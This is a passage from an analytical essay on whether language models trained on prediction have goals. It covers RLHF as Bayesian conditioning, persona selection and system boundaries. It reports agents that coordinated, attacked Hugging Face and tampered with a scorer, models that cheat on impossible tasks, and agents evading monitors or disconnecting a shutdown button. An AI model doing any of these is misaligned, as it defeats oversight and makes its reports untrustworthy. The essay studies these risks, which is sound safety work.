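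Porby has suggested measuring this weakness with a contest in which one model learns to pursue goals while another tries to detect the bias. If the first model reliably reached its goals undetected, passing the bias test would be little evidence of safety. The test is also less reliable if a model recognises it and behaves well during it.

### Post-training as a condition in the weights

A prompt conditions a model for one conversation, whereas post-training can make a similar change permanent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly, often with a penalty for diverging from the original model's outputs.

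Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives to a text x, q(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and β sets how much it counts. To find the best q, define

q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

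where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x) = β ln Z + β ln(q*(x)/p(x)). If we put this into J, the terms containing p cancel, leaving

J(q) = β ln Z − β Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/q*(x))

The remaining sum is the divergence of q from q*. It is never negative and is zero only when q = q*, so q* is the unique optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula using calculus and applies it to rewards based on human preferences and to automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

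This is the exp(r/β) weighting that we used for actions, applied to whole texts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as Bayes' rule, where the original model is the prior and exp(r/β) acts as evidence that the text is a good one. For example, a strict ban on swearing gives a text a weight of 1 if it contains no swear words and 0 if it does. If 20% of the original model's replies contained swearing, their probability drops to zero and every other reply becomes 1.25 times as likely, which is the same result as conditioning the original model on "contains no swearing".

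Ordinary prediction training can aim for the same result. Fan shows how to do this by sampling texts from the original model, weighting each by exp(r/β), and training the model to predict them. In Fan's experiments with Qwen3 models, methods with equally detailed feedback changed the model in nearly identical ways as long as the samples covered the good answers well, but their effects diverged when coverage was poor. So training with a reward doesn't by itself show that a model has acquired a kind of goal that prediction training couldn't give it.

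The penalty also limits how far the optimal model can move from the original. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that the optimal model can still produce everything the original could, and that no probability changes by more than a fixed factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that factor is exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, which is far too small to make DevilBot likely if it started at one in 10^500. That would require a β below about 0.0009.

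A change that can be described as conditioning can still be harmful. The reward r(x) = β ln(q(x)/p(x)) makes the formula produce any new distribution q that gives probability only to texts the original model p could produce, including one that behaves like a ruthless optimiser. The harm therefore depends more on the content and strength of the condition than on whether the reward can be written as one.

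A condition in the weights is also harder to remove than one in a prompt. In the notation f(c, x), post-training produces a new model that behaves as if c were always present. If c describes an assistant who cares about some outcome, the model may favour that outcome under nearly every prompt, and to that extent it is no longer goal-agnostic. The *FAQ* accepts that training for a "helpful assistant" character may build in values that no longer need an explicit condition, and may remove parts of the network that the character doesn't use. Porby expected the chatbots of 2023 to depart only slightly from goal agnosticism, and noted that users could still get past the character with unusual prompts.

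The bias test is more useful here because the original model is available, and porby suggests using its predictions as an approximate standard for the trained model's. If training has reached the optimum, the formula also gives the difference in reward between two answers. Suppose training raises one answer from 20% to 60% and lowers another from 40% to 10%. The odds of the first answer relative to the second have risen twelvefold, so its reward must be higher by β ln 12, or about 2.5β. Comparing many such pairs would show what training had favoured, but not any goal the original model already had.

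### Where the Bayesian reading fails

Without a penalty, there is no prior to update, and the model that maximises expected reward gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text. It would answer every request for a story with the same story. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions in translation, summarisation and other tasks, where models trained for reward became less fluent and less varied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that lowering β towards zero has nearly the same effect on texts as it had on actions.

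Developers can also limit the change by stopping training early, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes as an implicit penalty. It adds that PPO, a common training method, limits how far the model moves at each step. Leo Gao and colleagues found in experiments that an explicit penalty raised the score from the reward model for a given distance from the original model, but did not further improve performance on the true objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says the exact Bayesian result probably does not hold for these implicit penalties, but it treats such results as only suggestive of what happens in practice anyway.

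Imperfect optimisation is a wider problem. The formula gives the best probabilities for every possible text, but real training uses only a sample and adjusts a network step by step. Two networks could match q* closely on the training prompts and behave differently on new ones, and the formula doesn't describe how either produces its answers. Korbak and colleagues also note that their account doesn't explain why, during training from human feedback, the expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model.

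The reading is least reassuring when a single reward comes at the end of a long task. In the *FAQ*, porby imagines training a simulated two-legged robot that gets 100 points if it ever crosses a distant line and nothing otherwise. If a bug in the simulation lets it fly sideways at seven times the speed of sound, flying across the line earns the same 100 points as walking. Rewarding the robot at every step for moving like a person and saving energy would make it much less likely to learn to fly.

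An untrained network given such a distant reward would usually learn nothing. A capable language model will sometimes succeed, which gives training something to reinforce, and porby regards this as an area of increased risk. The model could learn any values that lead to the reward.

Suppose an agent cheats in one run in 1,000, and cheating fools the automatic scorer half the time. On a task that honest work solves in 10% of runs, cheating runs make up about 0.5% of the runs that pass. On a task that honest work can't solve, every run that passes is a cheating run. Conditioning on "the scorer accepted this" therefore selects an agent that cheats on impossible tasks, even if the original model was almost always honest. This is a correct application of Bayes' rule, but the developers had a different condition in mind.

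### Calibration after post-training

GPT-4 gave an early sign that post-training changes more than a model's conversational style. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report showed that post-training had clearly damaged GPT-4's calibration on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, as porby recounts in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*.

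Porby calls this an odd side effect rather than proof of a goal, and offers several possible causes. Reinforcement learning is often unstable. Training on a single score can also sacrifice any quality that the score doesn't measure. Or the model may have correctly learned something the feedback implied, such as that it should answer like a bureaucrat. The effect also depended on the prompt.

Reward training can damage calibration even when it works exactly as the formula describes. Suppose a model assigns answer A a 70% chance of being correct and answer B a 30% chance, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Because the reward is uncertain, each answer's weight depends on its expected reward. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.7e⁷ ≈ 768 for A and 0.3e³ ≈ 6 for B. The trained model therefore chooses A 99% of the time, although A is still correct only 70% of the time. Its probabilities now reflect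 which answer to give rather than how likely each answer is to be correct. It is unknown whether this happened to GPT-4, but since reward for correct answers can damage calibration by itself, lost calibration is weak evidence of an aim beyond answering well.

### Selecting a character or building a goal

Post-training might strengthen a character that the model could already produce, or it might build an agent with goals that no character in the training text had. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues mainly for the first view. On this account, prediction training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so users mostly see the Assistant's behaviour.

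Their best evidence comes from training whose effects spread in unexpected ways. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Insecure code has no obvious connection with world domination, but it is evidence about what kind of person would write it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 98% chance of being a careful programmer, a 1% chance of being malicious and a 1% chance of being careless. Suppose also that these characters would leave a security hole in a simple program 0.1%, 50% and 20% of the time. After one program with a security hole, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is about 63%, and after two it is 86%. Training on thousands of these programs would make it hard for the model to avoid becoming a malicious character,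 which would behave badly in other conversations too.

The same reasoning explains why a remedy called inoculation prompting works. If the training request openly asks for insecure code, a careful programmer might write it as readily as a malicious one, so the code doesn't change how probable each one is. In experiments described by Marks and colleagues, models trained this way did not become broadly misaligned, even though the code was the same. This difference would be hard to explain if training simply strengthened whatever the model does.

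A model can also learn how a character behaves from statements about the character, without examples of that behavior. Researchers trained a model on many sentences saying that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, even though it had not been trained on any German replies.

Character selection also makes it harder to interpret what a model says about its goals. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and Claude continued that the goal was making paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, which is a standard example in stories about AI takeovers. The model probably gave the kind of secret goal that an AI character in a story would have.

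Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. Marks and colleagues report that researchers can make the Assistant secretive or sarcastic by adding the patterns that are active when the model reads about such people. *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones* describes a method that keeps a model close to the Assistant by limiting its internal activity. The method cut the share of harmful responses from 83% to 41% in Qwen3 32B and from 65% to 33% in Llama 3.3 70B, with little effect on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The article concludes that training ties a model to its helpful character only loosely.

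These results show that the Assistant relies on traits the model learned from text about other characters. The Assistant could still have new goals, because a goal acquired during reward training could use the same traits.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much their account explains. They contrast two pictures, both compatible with good behaviour by the Assistant. In one, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In the other, it is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes.

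*LLMs roleplay characters* criticises most developers for putting almost no effort into making the Assistant a coherent person and leaving the original model to infer what sort of person would behave like the Assistant. The selected character may therefore have no settled goals in situations its developers never considered. A reader's comment under *The persona selection model*, a forum copy of the post, says that circuitry that simulates an author explains both prompting and the appearance of science-fiction clichés in AI behaviour. The commenter seems to think this circuitry is poor at introspection and at recognising its own situation. If so, a model that is good at both must have acquired those abilities some other way, possibly in later training.

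The account may also explain too much, because one can usually find a character to match almost any behaviour after seeing it. The account is more convincing when it predicts the result in advance, as it does for inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona would count against the account.

### The Hugging Face incident

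Most of this evidence concerns conversation, but the agents involved in a serious incident in July 2026 were working on long technical tasks. They had also been through far more than prediction training. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined what they did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to the agents' reasoning and messages.

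On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret code called a flag. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with these tasks.

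The agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR, they seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

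The agents' behaviour fits our working test for goal-directedness unusually well. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned a pass, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained it. So they looked for ways to replace the target software, alter the records or tamper with the scoring. They acted on what they believed the effects of their actions would be, and many agents with different tasks worked towards the same result, a passing score, which was not what their tasks had asked for. Agents joined the attack even after recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

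Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This looks like loyalty to a group, but some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, and so had little to lose.

Porby's argument about prediction training doesn't cover OpenAI's agents, because it depends on a separate score for each token of a fixed text, and these agents had also been through reinforcement learning. The incident shows that a model which began as a predictor can become part of a system that pursues a score persistently and against its instructions. Given the reinforcement learning, it doesn't show that a pure predictor has hidden goals.

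It is less clear how the agents came to pursue the score. Reward training could have favoured cheating on impossible tasks, as in the calculation above. The agents may also have been playing the part of hackers in a competition, where finding an unintended way to win is often admired. Both explanations could be true, since training could have selected the character that won most often.

METR's report can't settle this. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, and its investigators had to leave much of the analysis of the enormous records to often unreliable AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour. They would need to know whether those runs included impossible tasks, and whether they rewarded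 agents that fooled the scorer.

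## Where the boundary of the system is drawn

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to get a passing score. That goal could belong to the model's weights, to each agent with its instructions and tools, or to all the agents together with the messages they shared. Each answer draws the boundary between the system and its environment in a different place. Similarly, a thermostat arguably has a goal if its dial setting counts as part of it, and has none otherwise.

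### Seven boundaries

The table below lists seven boundaries, three for the heated room and four for the system that repairs a website's contact form. The language model is assumed to be trained only on prediction.

| What counts as the system | What is fixed | What can still vary | Does an unconditional preference remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model of the room | The heat equation | The target, the weather, the heating, and which of them to solve for | No |
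| A thermostat with a dial | The wiring | The dial and the room's temperature | Not for any one temperature |
| The thermostat with its dial glued at 20 °C | The wiring and the target | The room's temperature | Yes, for 20 °C, if a thermostat can have preferences at all |
| A language model's weights | The weights | All of the text | No, if porby is right about prediction training |
| The weights with a fixed prompt | The weights and the opening text | The rest of the text | Perhaps, if the character keeps its aim whatever text follows |
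| The same with tools and memory | Also the software and its connections | What the tools return and what people add to the record | Perhaps, and the system can now act on it |
| All of it with the operator | Also the person who gives the instructions | The rest of the world | Yes, because the person has preferences |

A preference is unconditional if it holds for every input that the system can still receive, so the last column depends on the one before it. Gluing the thermostat's dial leaves only one possible c in f(c, x), so any goal that fits the thermostat at that setting fits it at every setting it can still have.

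Somebody can get from the second row to the third either by gluing the dial or by leaving it free and defining the system as "the thermostat set to 20 °C", as porby did with the thermostat set to 72 degrees. The heater comes on at the same moments in both cases, but only the glue stops a person from turning the dial.

One could object that even a thermostat with a free dial has a fixed preference, that the room match the dial. By the same reasoning, an obedient language model always prefers that the world match its instructions. Porby recognises such a preference by looking for instrumental behaviour. A device with this preference could turn its own dial down so that a match took less heating. An ordinary thermostat fitted with a motor that could turn the dial would not do this, because it has no mechanism for finding easier ways to get a match. A language model with a real preference for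 fulfilled requests might persuade its users to ask for easier things. Experiments could show whether a particular model does so.

The fixed prompt constrains a language model less reliably than glue keeps a dial in place. Later text can outweigh the opening text, as it did when Bing's chatbot began threatening its users, so the entry in the table is only "perhaps". Adding tools lets the character affect the server, but it also adds error logs, web pages and other people's messages to the record, and these may change the character.

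In the last row, the prompt comes from inside the system. If the operator changes "repair" to "remove", we would describe the result as a new system with a new goal if we drew the boundary around the prompted model, but as the same system with a changed plan if we included the operator. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* draws a similarly wide boundary, treating humans, AI agents and their environment as interacting parts of one "agentic system".

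A wider boundary doesn't always add preferences. DevilBot has strong preferences, but the box that contains DevilBot, InertBot and a switch has none that hold in both positions of the switch. Porby says that combining goal-agnostic systems, or adding trivial software to one, may or may not produce another goal-agnostic system, so each combination needs its own check.

### The trainer, the model and the character

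In the discussion under the *FAQ*, a commenter asked porby why a learning process that people can program doesn't count as goal-agnostic. Porby replied that one first has to draw a box around the agent in question. If prediction training has produced a goal-agnostic model, the training process itself still isn't goal-agnostic, because one can describe it as having preferences about the model, which is outside it. A character that the model produces when conditioned on goal-directed behaviour isn't goal-agnostic either. These claims are consistent because the training process, the model and the character are different systems.

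The commenter's word "programmable" does fit a training algorithm whose data and loss are still open. Like the thermostat with a free dial, such an algorithm will push a network towards predicting recipes or towards winning games, depending on the data and loss it is given. Once those are fixed, it pushes many different starting networks towards much the same behaviour. Porby seems to have meant a training run with a fixed loss, and the commenter an algorithm that was still open, so both could be right.

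The commenter then asked which unconditional preferences would remain if someone cloned porby a few billion times and adjusted each clone's upbringing until the results were satisfactory. Porby answered that the resulting person would still be human and so presumably not goal-agnostic. Although the person's preferences would have depended on the selection process, they are conditional only if they depend on the person's present inputs. Likewise, a preference that post-training has built into a language model is unconditional if it holds under every prompt, even though other training examples would have produced a different preference.

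In another of the commenter's cases, porby is a digital brain whose unpleasant boss stops and restarts the simulation whenever porby's preferences prevail over the boss's. Porby replied that the person in the simulation still has preferences and the boss is overriding them. Counting the boss as part of the system doesn't make it goal-agnostic either, because the pair expresses the person's preferences as filtered by the boss's. If the person always tries to order fish and the boss forbids anything expensive, they will order cheap fish. Likewise, a filter that blocks some of a language model's commands doesn't remove any preferences the model has.

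### Device or agent

Porby decides these cases by judgement. Several researchers have looked for a formal test instead. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for what a system does. A "device" explanation is a rule that gives an output for each input. An "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts the actions that would serve it, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, they apply Bayes' rule:

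P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

One test of this used a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to one.

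Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge" between device and agent, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. In one version of their method, each extra bit in a description halves its starting probability. Suppose both descriptions predict the thermostat perfectly, and the rule takes 20 bits to write down and the goal 22. The device explanation is then four times as likely. But the lengths depend on the language used for the descriptions, and a language with a short word for "keep near" could reverse the result.

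The agent explanation has a bigger advantage for a prompted chess player. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which can play well without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device would require a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. The same is true of a language model given a grandmaster's game, except that the model has another short description, "it continues the record as a strong player would". The two descriptions predict nearly the same moves while the rules stay the same, so watching ordinary games won't distinguish them.

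The period over which a system is observed also matters. In one of the maze tests, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If an agent could have only one goal, the odds would favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent explanation include an occasional change of goal, the odds favoured it by about 700 trillion to one. They conclude that a system can change its goals and still count as an agent if it does so rarely. A language model might count as an agent during an hour of chess, but over a thousand unrelated conversations the same model would change goals constantly and look more like a device.

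### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* objects that Orseau's method could count the water-blocking rock as an agent, because the method is based only on a system's actual behavior. The paper instead uses the counterfactual test that we adopted earlier.

Its example is a mouse choosing between two squares, with cheese in the right-hand one 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. Because the mouse changes its choice when the consequences change, it is an agent under this definition.

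To find out what the mouse is after, one can also make its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. One could test the repair system in the same way, by making sure that restarting the server no longer affected the contact form. A system whose goal was a working form would then no longer adjust its behavior to whether its restart command worked.

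The thermostat fails the test, since it would keep cooling a cold room if somebody replaced its heater with a cooler. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have wired it the other way round. *Discovering Agents* therefore counts the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. The paper treats most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The finished policy won't adapt to a changed environment, but training in that environment would have produced a different policy. On this view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

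A prompted language model is a harder case because it can change its behavior without any change to its weights. Suppose the command for restarting the server now shuts it down, and the log shows this. A competent model would read the log and try something else. If the log counts as part of the system, the system has changed how it chooses commands, but if only the weights count, the system hasn't adapted, because the same function has received different text.

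The actor-critic system in reinforcement learning comes closest to a predictor that gains a goal through its connections to other components. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action the critic rates highest. The critic's objective is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to follow the critic's ratings. Neither has the objective of getting more reward, but together they steer towards it. *Discovering Agents* warns that a diagram which treats only the critic as an agent leads to the false conclusion that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. The detailed diagram should show both components as agents, but a coarser diagram that merges them into one agent is also accurate and shows the pursuit of reward directly.

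The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the diagram omits a decision, the test may mislabel something affected by that decision as the decision itself. For example, if a diagram of the heated room leaves out the person, the test could treat the position of the dial as a decision. If the diagram omits what an agent ultimately values, the test labels an earlier step as the goal. Leaving out the person's comfort would make 20 °C look valuable for its own sake.

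Including the person creates a different problem. When a human and a robot share exactly the same objective, the procedure in *Discovering Agents* assigns all their decisions to a single agent. *Discovering Agents* describes this as an error to fix in later work. The procedure would probably make the same error with an operator and a language model that share the goal of repairing the contact form, so it is a poor guide to who is responsible for what in the last row of the table.

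### Scoring the thermostat

The measure by MacDermott that we met earlier gives a score instead of a yes or no, namely how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For a single choice among n actions, it is

score = average of ln(probability predicted from the goal) − ln(1/n)

The predicted probabilities allow for mistakes, because the method considers every level of competence, from random to perfect, and uses the one that fits best. In an example where the cheese is on the left or right equally often, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

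We can use this score to compare the second and third rows of the table. Suppose a room starts each day at 15 °C and ends at 20 °C if the thermostat turns the heater on, or at 10 °C if it doesn't. The dial is at 20 on half the days and at 10 on the others, and the thermostat always obeys it. The thermostat scores 0 for goals that depend only on the room's temperature, because it heats on half the days and no fixed preference for warm or cold rooms predicts which half. It scores 0.69 for the goal "the room matches the dial". If we glue the dial at 20, it scores 0.69 for the goal "the room is at 20 °C".

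MacDermott makes the same point about agents that take instructions: we can fully see their goal-directedness only if we count the instruction as part of the goal. If half of all users ask a language model to repair contact forms and half ask it to remove them, a perfectly obedient model scores 0 for the goal "the form works". If nine in ten ask for repairs, the same model scores 0.37. The score describes how a system behaves across the situations it meets, so we can't determine from the score alone whether a preference for working forms comes from the weights or from the users.

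Disconnecting the tools brings the score for the contact form to zero, even if the model still writes sensible repair commands, because MacDermott proves that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. Scoring the model on its own text instead would be uninformative because, as we saw, every system fits some utility function over its own outputs. The experimenter therefore has to pick an outcome beyond the text and may pick the wrong one, so a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

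A high score can also mislead. In our example, a heater jammed in the "on" position would score 0.69 for 20 °C, the same as the thermostat with the glued dial. Varying the starting temperature would reveal the fault. A thermostat wired to a cooler by mistake would also score 0.69, because the measure gives the same score for reliably driving the room away from 20 °C as for reliably heating it to 20 °C. MacDermott notes that the measure could instead give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance. This would distinguish the miswired thermostat from the working one, but neither version measures whether a designer would correct the wiring.

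### Is the choice of boundary arbitrary?

All three tests require somebody to decide what to include in the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues, concludes that nobody can measure agency without a reference frame, a set of commitments made beforehand. It starts from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. It then argues that each of these four properties depends on a choice.

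The paper illustrates the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. In a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could be drawn around the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice can even change which policy is best. The paper's argument about the source of action relies on the result in *Discovering Agents* that some choices of variables reveal an agent and others don't.

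As we saw, the paper argues that we can explain any system as if it had a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C fits a goal, and any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is zero everywhere. For adaptation, the paper considers a fixed rule that gives an action for each situation. We could call the rule adaptive because its actions change with the situation, or not adaptive because the rule itself never changes. We met the same difficulty with the language model and its log.

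The paper calls its argument purely philosophical and leaves a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of the main claim to future work. It shows convincingly that one has to make these choices, but is less convincing when it calls them arbitrary. A passenger on a train and a person on the platform disagree about how fast a suitcase on the train is moving, but agree about whether it will fall off the rack. Likewise, two people may disagree about whether the broken thermostat has a goal, but will agree that turning its dial does nothing. The paper also mentions choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which would make some frames better than others.

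*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to what counts as "outside", which objects one recognises, how far ahead one looks, and how the system maintains itself. It denies that this dependence is an "arbitrary observer effect", because these choices are part of specifying the level of description, and it compares systems only under matching choices. By that standard, it would be unfair to compare a bare language model with a thermostat whose dial is glued in place, since only the thermostat comes with its target included.

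*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to tests that model an agent from outside, including the one in *Discovering Agents*, because their results may vary with the observer. It looks for a mechanism inside the system that initiates its actions, and requires an agent to determine its own goals. A thermostat that a person sets and a language model that a person prompts both seem to fail this requirement. But if the system includes the person who turns the dial or writes the prompt, the goal does come from inside it, so this approach still requires us to decide what counts as inside the system.

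### Does the room control the thermostat?

If the boundary is a free choice, one could draw it around the room and say that the room controls the thermostat. The room's temperature switches the heater on and off, just as the heater changes the room's temperature. People have used this example to argue that calling the thermostat the controller is only a convention.

Opening a window shows that one of the two descriptions is better. With the window shut, our earlier thermostat keeps the room at about 20.5 °C on average and runs the heater in 39% of steps. With the window open, the average falls to 19 °C and the heater runs in 70% of steps. If the heater had still run in only 39% of steps, the average would have fallen to about 12.8 °C. Whichever part we call the controller, the loop keeps the temperature fairly steady but not the heater's workload.

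We can locate the target by turning the thermostat's dial. Moving it from 20 to 15 lowers the temperature the room settles around, whereas changing the room, such as by adding insulation, mostly changes how long the heater runs. Anyone who described the room as pursuing a target for the heater would have to explain why the heater's running time changes so easily when the temperature doesn't.

The test in *Discovering Agents* separates the thermostat from the room less clearly. If we reversed the thermostat's response, so that it heated a warm room and left a cold one alone, the room would gain and lose heat as before. The thermostat wouldn't adapt either if somebody reversed the heater. The two differ only when we include the people who made them. The thermostat's designers would correct its wiring to keep the temperature near the dial setting, whereas builders don't normally design a room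 to keep a heater on a particular schedule. But sometimes an owner insulates the walls so that the heater runs less often. The owner and the room together then control the heater, and would miss their target if somebody opened all the windows.

Another reply is to look at how the parts work. If a controller has to store a goal and a model of the world and search for actions that serve the goal, the predictive controller that solved the heat equation qualifies, but the room and a plain thermostat don't. This standard also needs some judgement. If a bacterium has sensors for heat, light and salt that each trigger a movement, one could describe it as searching a three-dimensional map, but it might only be reacting to each sensor in turn.

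### What stays the same when the boundary moves

Suppose the repair system has deleted a contact form. One engineer says the model wanted to delete it, and another says the model wanted nothing and the goal was in the request. If both expect the deletions to stop once somebody corrects the request, they disagree only about where to draw the boundary. If the first engineer expects the same model to delete forms under unrelated requests too, they disagree about the facts, and a few trials could settle it.

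They can also predict the effects of other changes without agreeing on what to call the agent. If somebody disconnects the command line, the model may continue to write commands, but the server won't change. If somebody deletes the request before the model has written anything, the model has little information about which job to do, but it would probably continue the repair if a long record of repair commands were already there.

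Describing these changes still involves choices, such as whether to treat the request and the record as separate. But once the engineers agree on exactly which text to delete or which cable to unplug, the server's response doesn't depend on how they describe the system.

For most purposes, it is sensible to draw the boundary around the parts that will stay together. A company that copies a model's weights into a new product leaves the old prompt behind, so it needs to know how the weights behave under other prompts. A customer who buys a finished assistant gets the weights, a hidden prompt and some tools together, and can't remove the prompt. That customer needs to know how the whole assistant behaves, even though the weights would have no goal without the prompt.

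## Whether an agent built on a goal-free predictor is safer

A customer who buys a finished assistant is affected by the assistant's goals, even if the model inside it has none. A goal-free model helps them only if it makes a safe assistant easier to build, and porby thinks it does. The *FAQ* calls goal-agnostic systems "a more forgiving foundation" for building other agents. Developers can add goals gradually and correct their mistakes, whereas someone who starts a powerful optimiser has to give it the right goal on the first attempt.

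### What each system does by default

Porby's argument starts with the two chess players described earlier. One is a predictor conditioned to play at a superhuman level, and the other is an unlimited search for the surest way not to lose.

Suppose that brilliant play loses one game in 10,000, and that brilliant play combined with drugging the opponent's coffee loses one in a million. The search program drugs the coffee because its objective counts only losses, and it would do so for any improvement, however small. Conditioning the predictor on a win multiplies the probability of drugging by only 0.999999/0.9999, or about 1.0001. If one recorded player in a billion drugged an opponent, the predictor will do it about once in a billion games.

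Porby puts the two systems at opposite ends of a scale. Given an empty prompt, the predictor produces arbitrary text. The search program is dangerous as soon as someone runs it with almost any goal. Its owner would need either a perfect goal or perfect security, and porby expects them to have neither.

A predictor can also infer what a request leaves unsaid. Porby imagines somebody asking for a really good recipe and receiving a program that launches a powerful new AI system to find one. Nobody would think to forbid this in the request, but a model that predicts human conversation well can infer that the person didn't mean this. In 2023, porby thought GPT-4 could already do so. Writing a formula for a strong optimiser that covers every such case is much harder. Porby admits that producing text that shows understanding is different from acting on that understanding, but argues from experience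 with chatbots that the gap is manageable.

Designers can also keep optimisation mild. In the formula exp(r/β), a smaller β gives the reward r more weight relative to the original probabilities. Suppose a flawed reward gives some exploit two points more than honest work, and the exploit starts at odds of one in a million. At β = 1 the odds rise to about seven in a million. With the same flaw at β = 0.1, they rise to about 485 to 1 in favour of the exploit. Porby expects that most attempts to aim a model will miss slightly, and writes that "slight quirks are death" in a sufficiently strong optimiser.

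Limiting how hard an agent optimises doesn't make a badly chosen target safe. A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of ordinary actions, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. Porby finds even this worrying if the score is wrong, because ordinary human actions include those of murderers. The *FAQ* recommends letting the model fill the gaps in a request instead of writing targets by hand.

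Simple safeguards also work better when nothing is trying to defeat them. Porby suggests having several independent programs monitor a system's outputs and stop it if any one raises an alarm. If each of five monitors misses 20% of dangerous outputs, and their misses are independent, all five will miss about one dangerous output in 3,000. An agent trying to evade them would look for outputs that all five miss, so the misses would no longer be independent and the one-in-3,000 figure would not hold.

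A goal-agnostic model has no reason to disguise its internal activity, because doing so would be instrumental behaviour for a goal it doesn't have. Porby argues that this holds even while the model plays a liar, since the machinery that produces the lies stays as readable as the machinery that predicts chess moves. The argument assumes that training doesn't target the internal activity. If developers reward a model for looking truthful to a probe that reads this activity, they may teach it to fool the probe. A model with nothing to hide can also be very hard to read, so researchers' tools could work on it but might still fail.

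### An agent that leaves its off switch alone

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal after it is switched off. Raymond D (2024), in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, argues that an agent made by conditioning a predictor needn't resist, and illustrates this with a "Shutdown Game".

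A player tries to get a high score in an Atari game. In 1% of games, a supervisor presses a button that stops the player and sets the score to zero. The player can disconnect the button at any time without losing a move. The best policy is to disconnect it immediately, and ordinary reinforcement learning would find that policy.

A Decision Transformer trained on records of the game probably wouldn't disconnect the button. Suppose that players who aren't shut down get a high score half the time, and that 2% of recorded players disconnected the button. The players who disconnected it got a high score in 50% of games, and the others in 49.5%. Conditioning on a high score therefore raises the probability of disconnecting the button only from 2% to 2.02%. The agent plays well because it imitates high scorers, who rarely disconnected the button.

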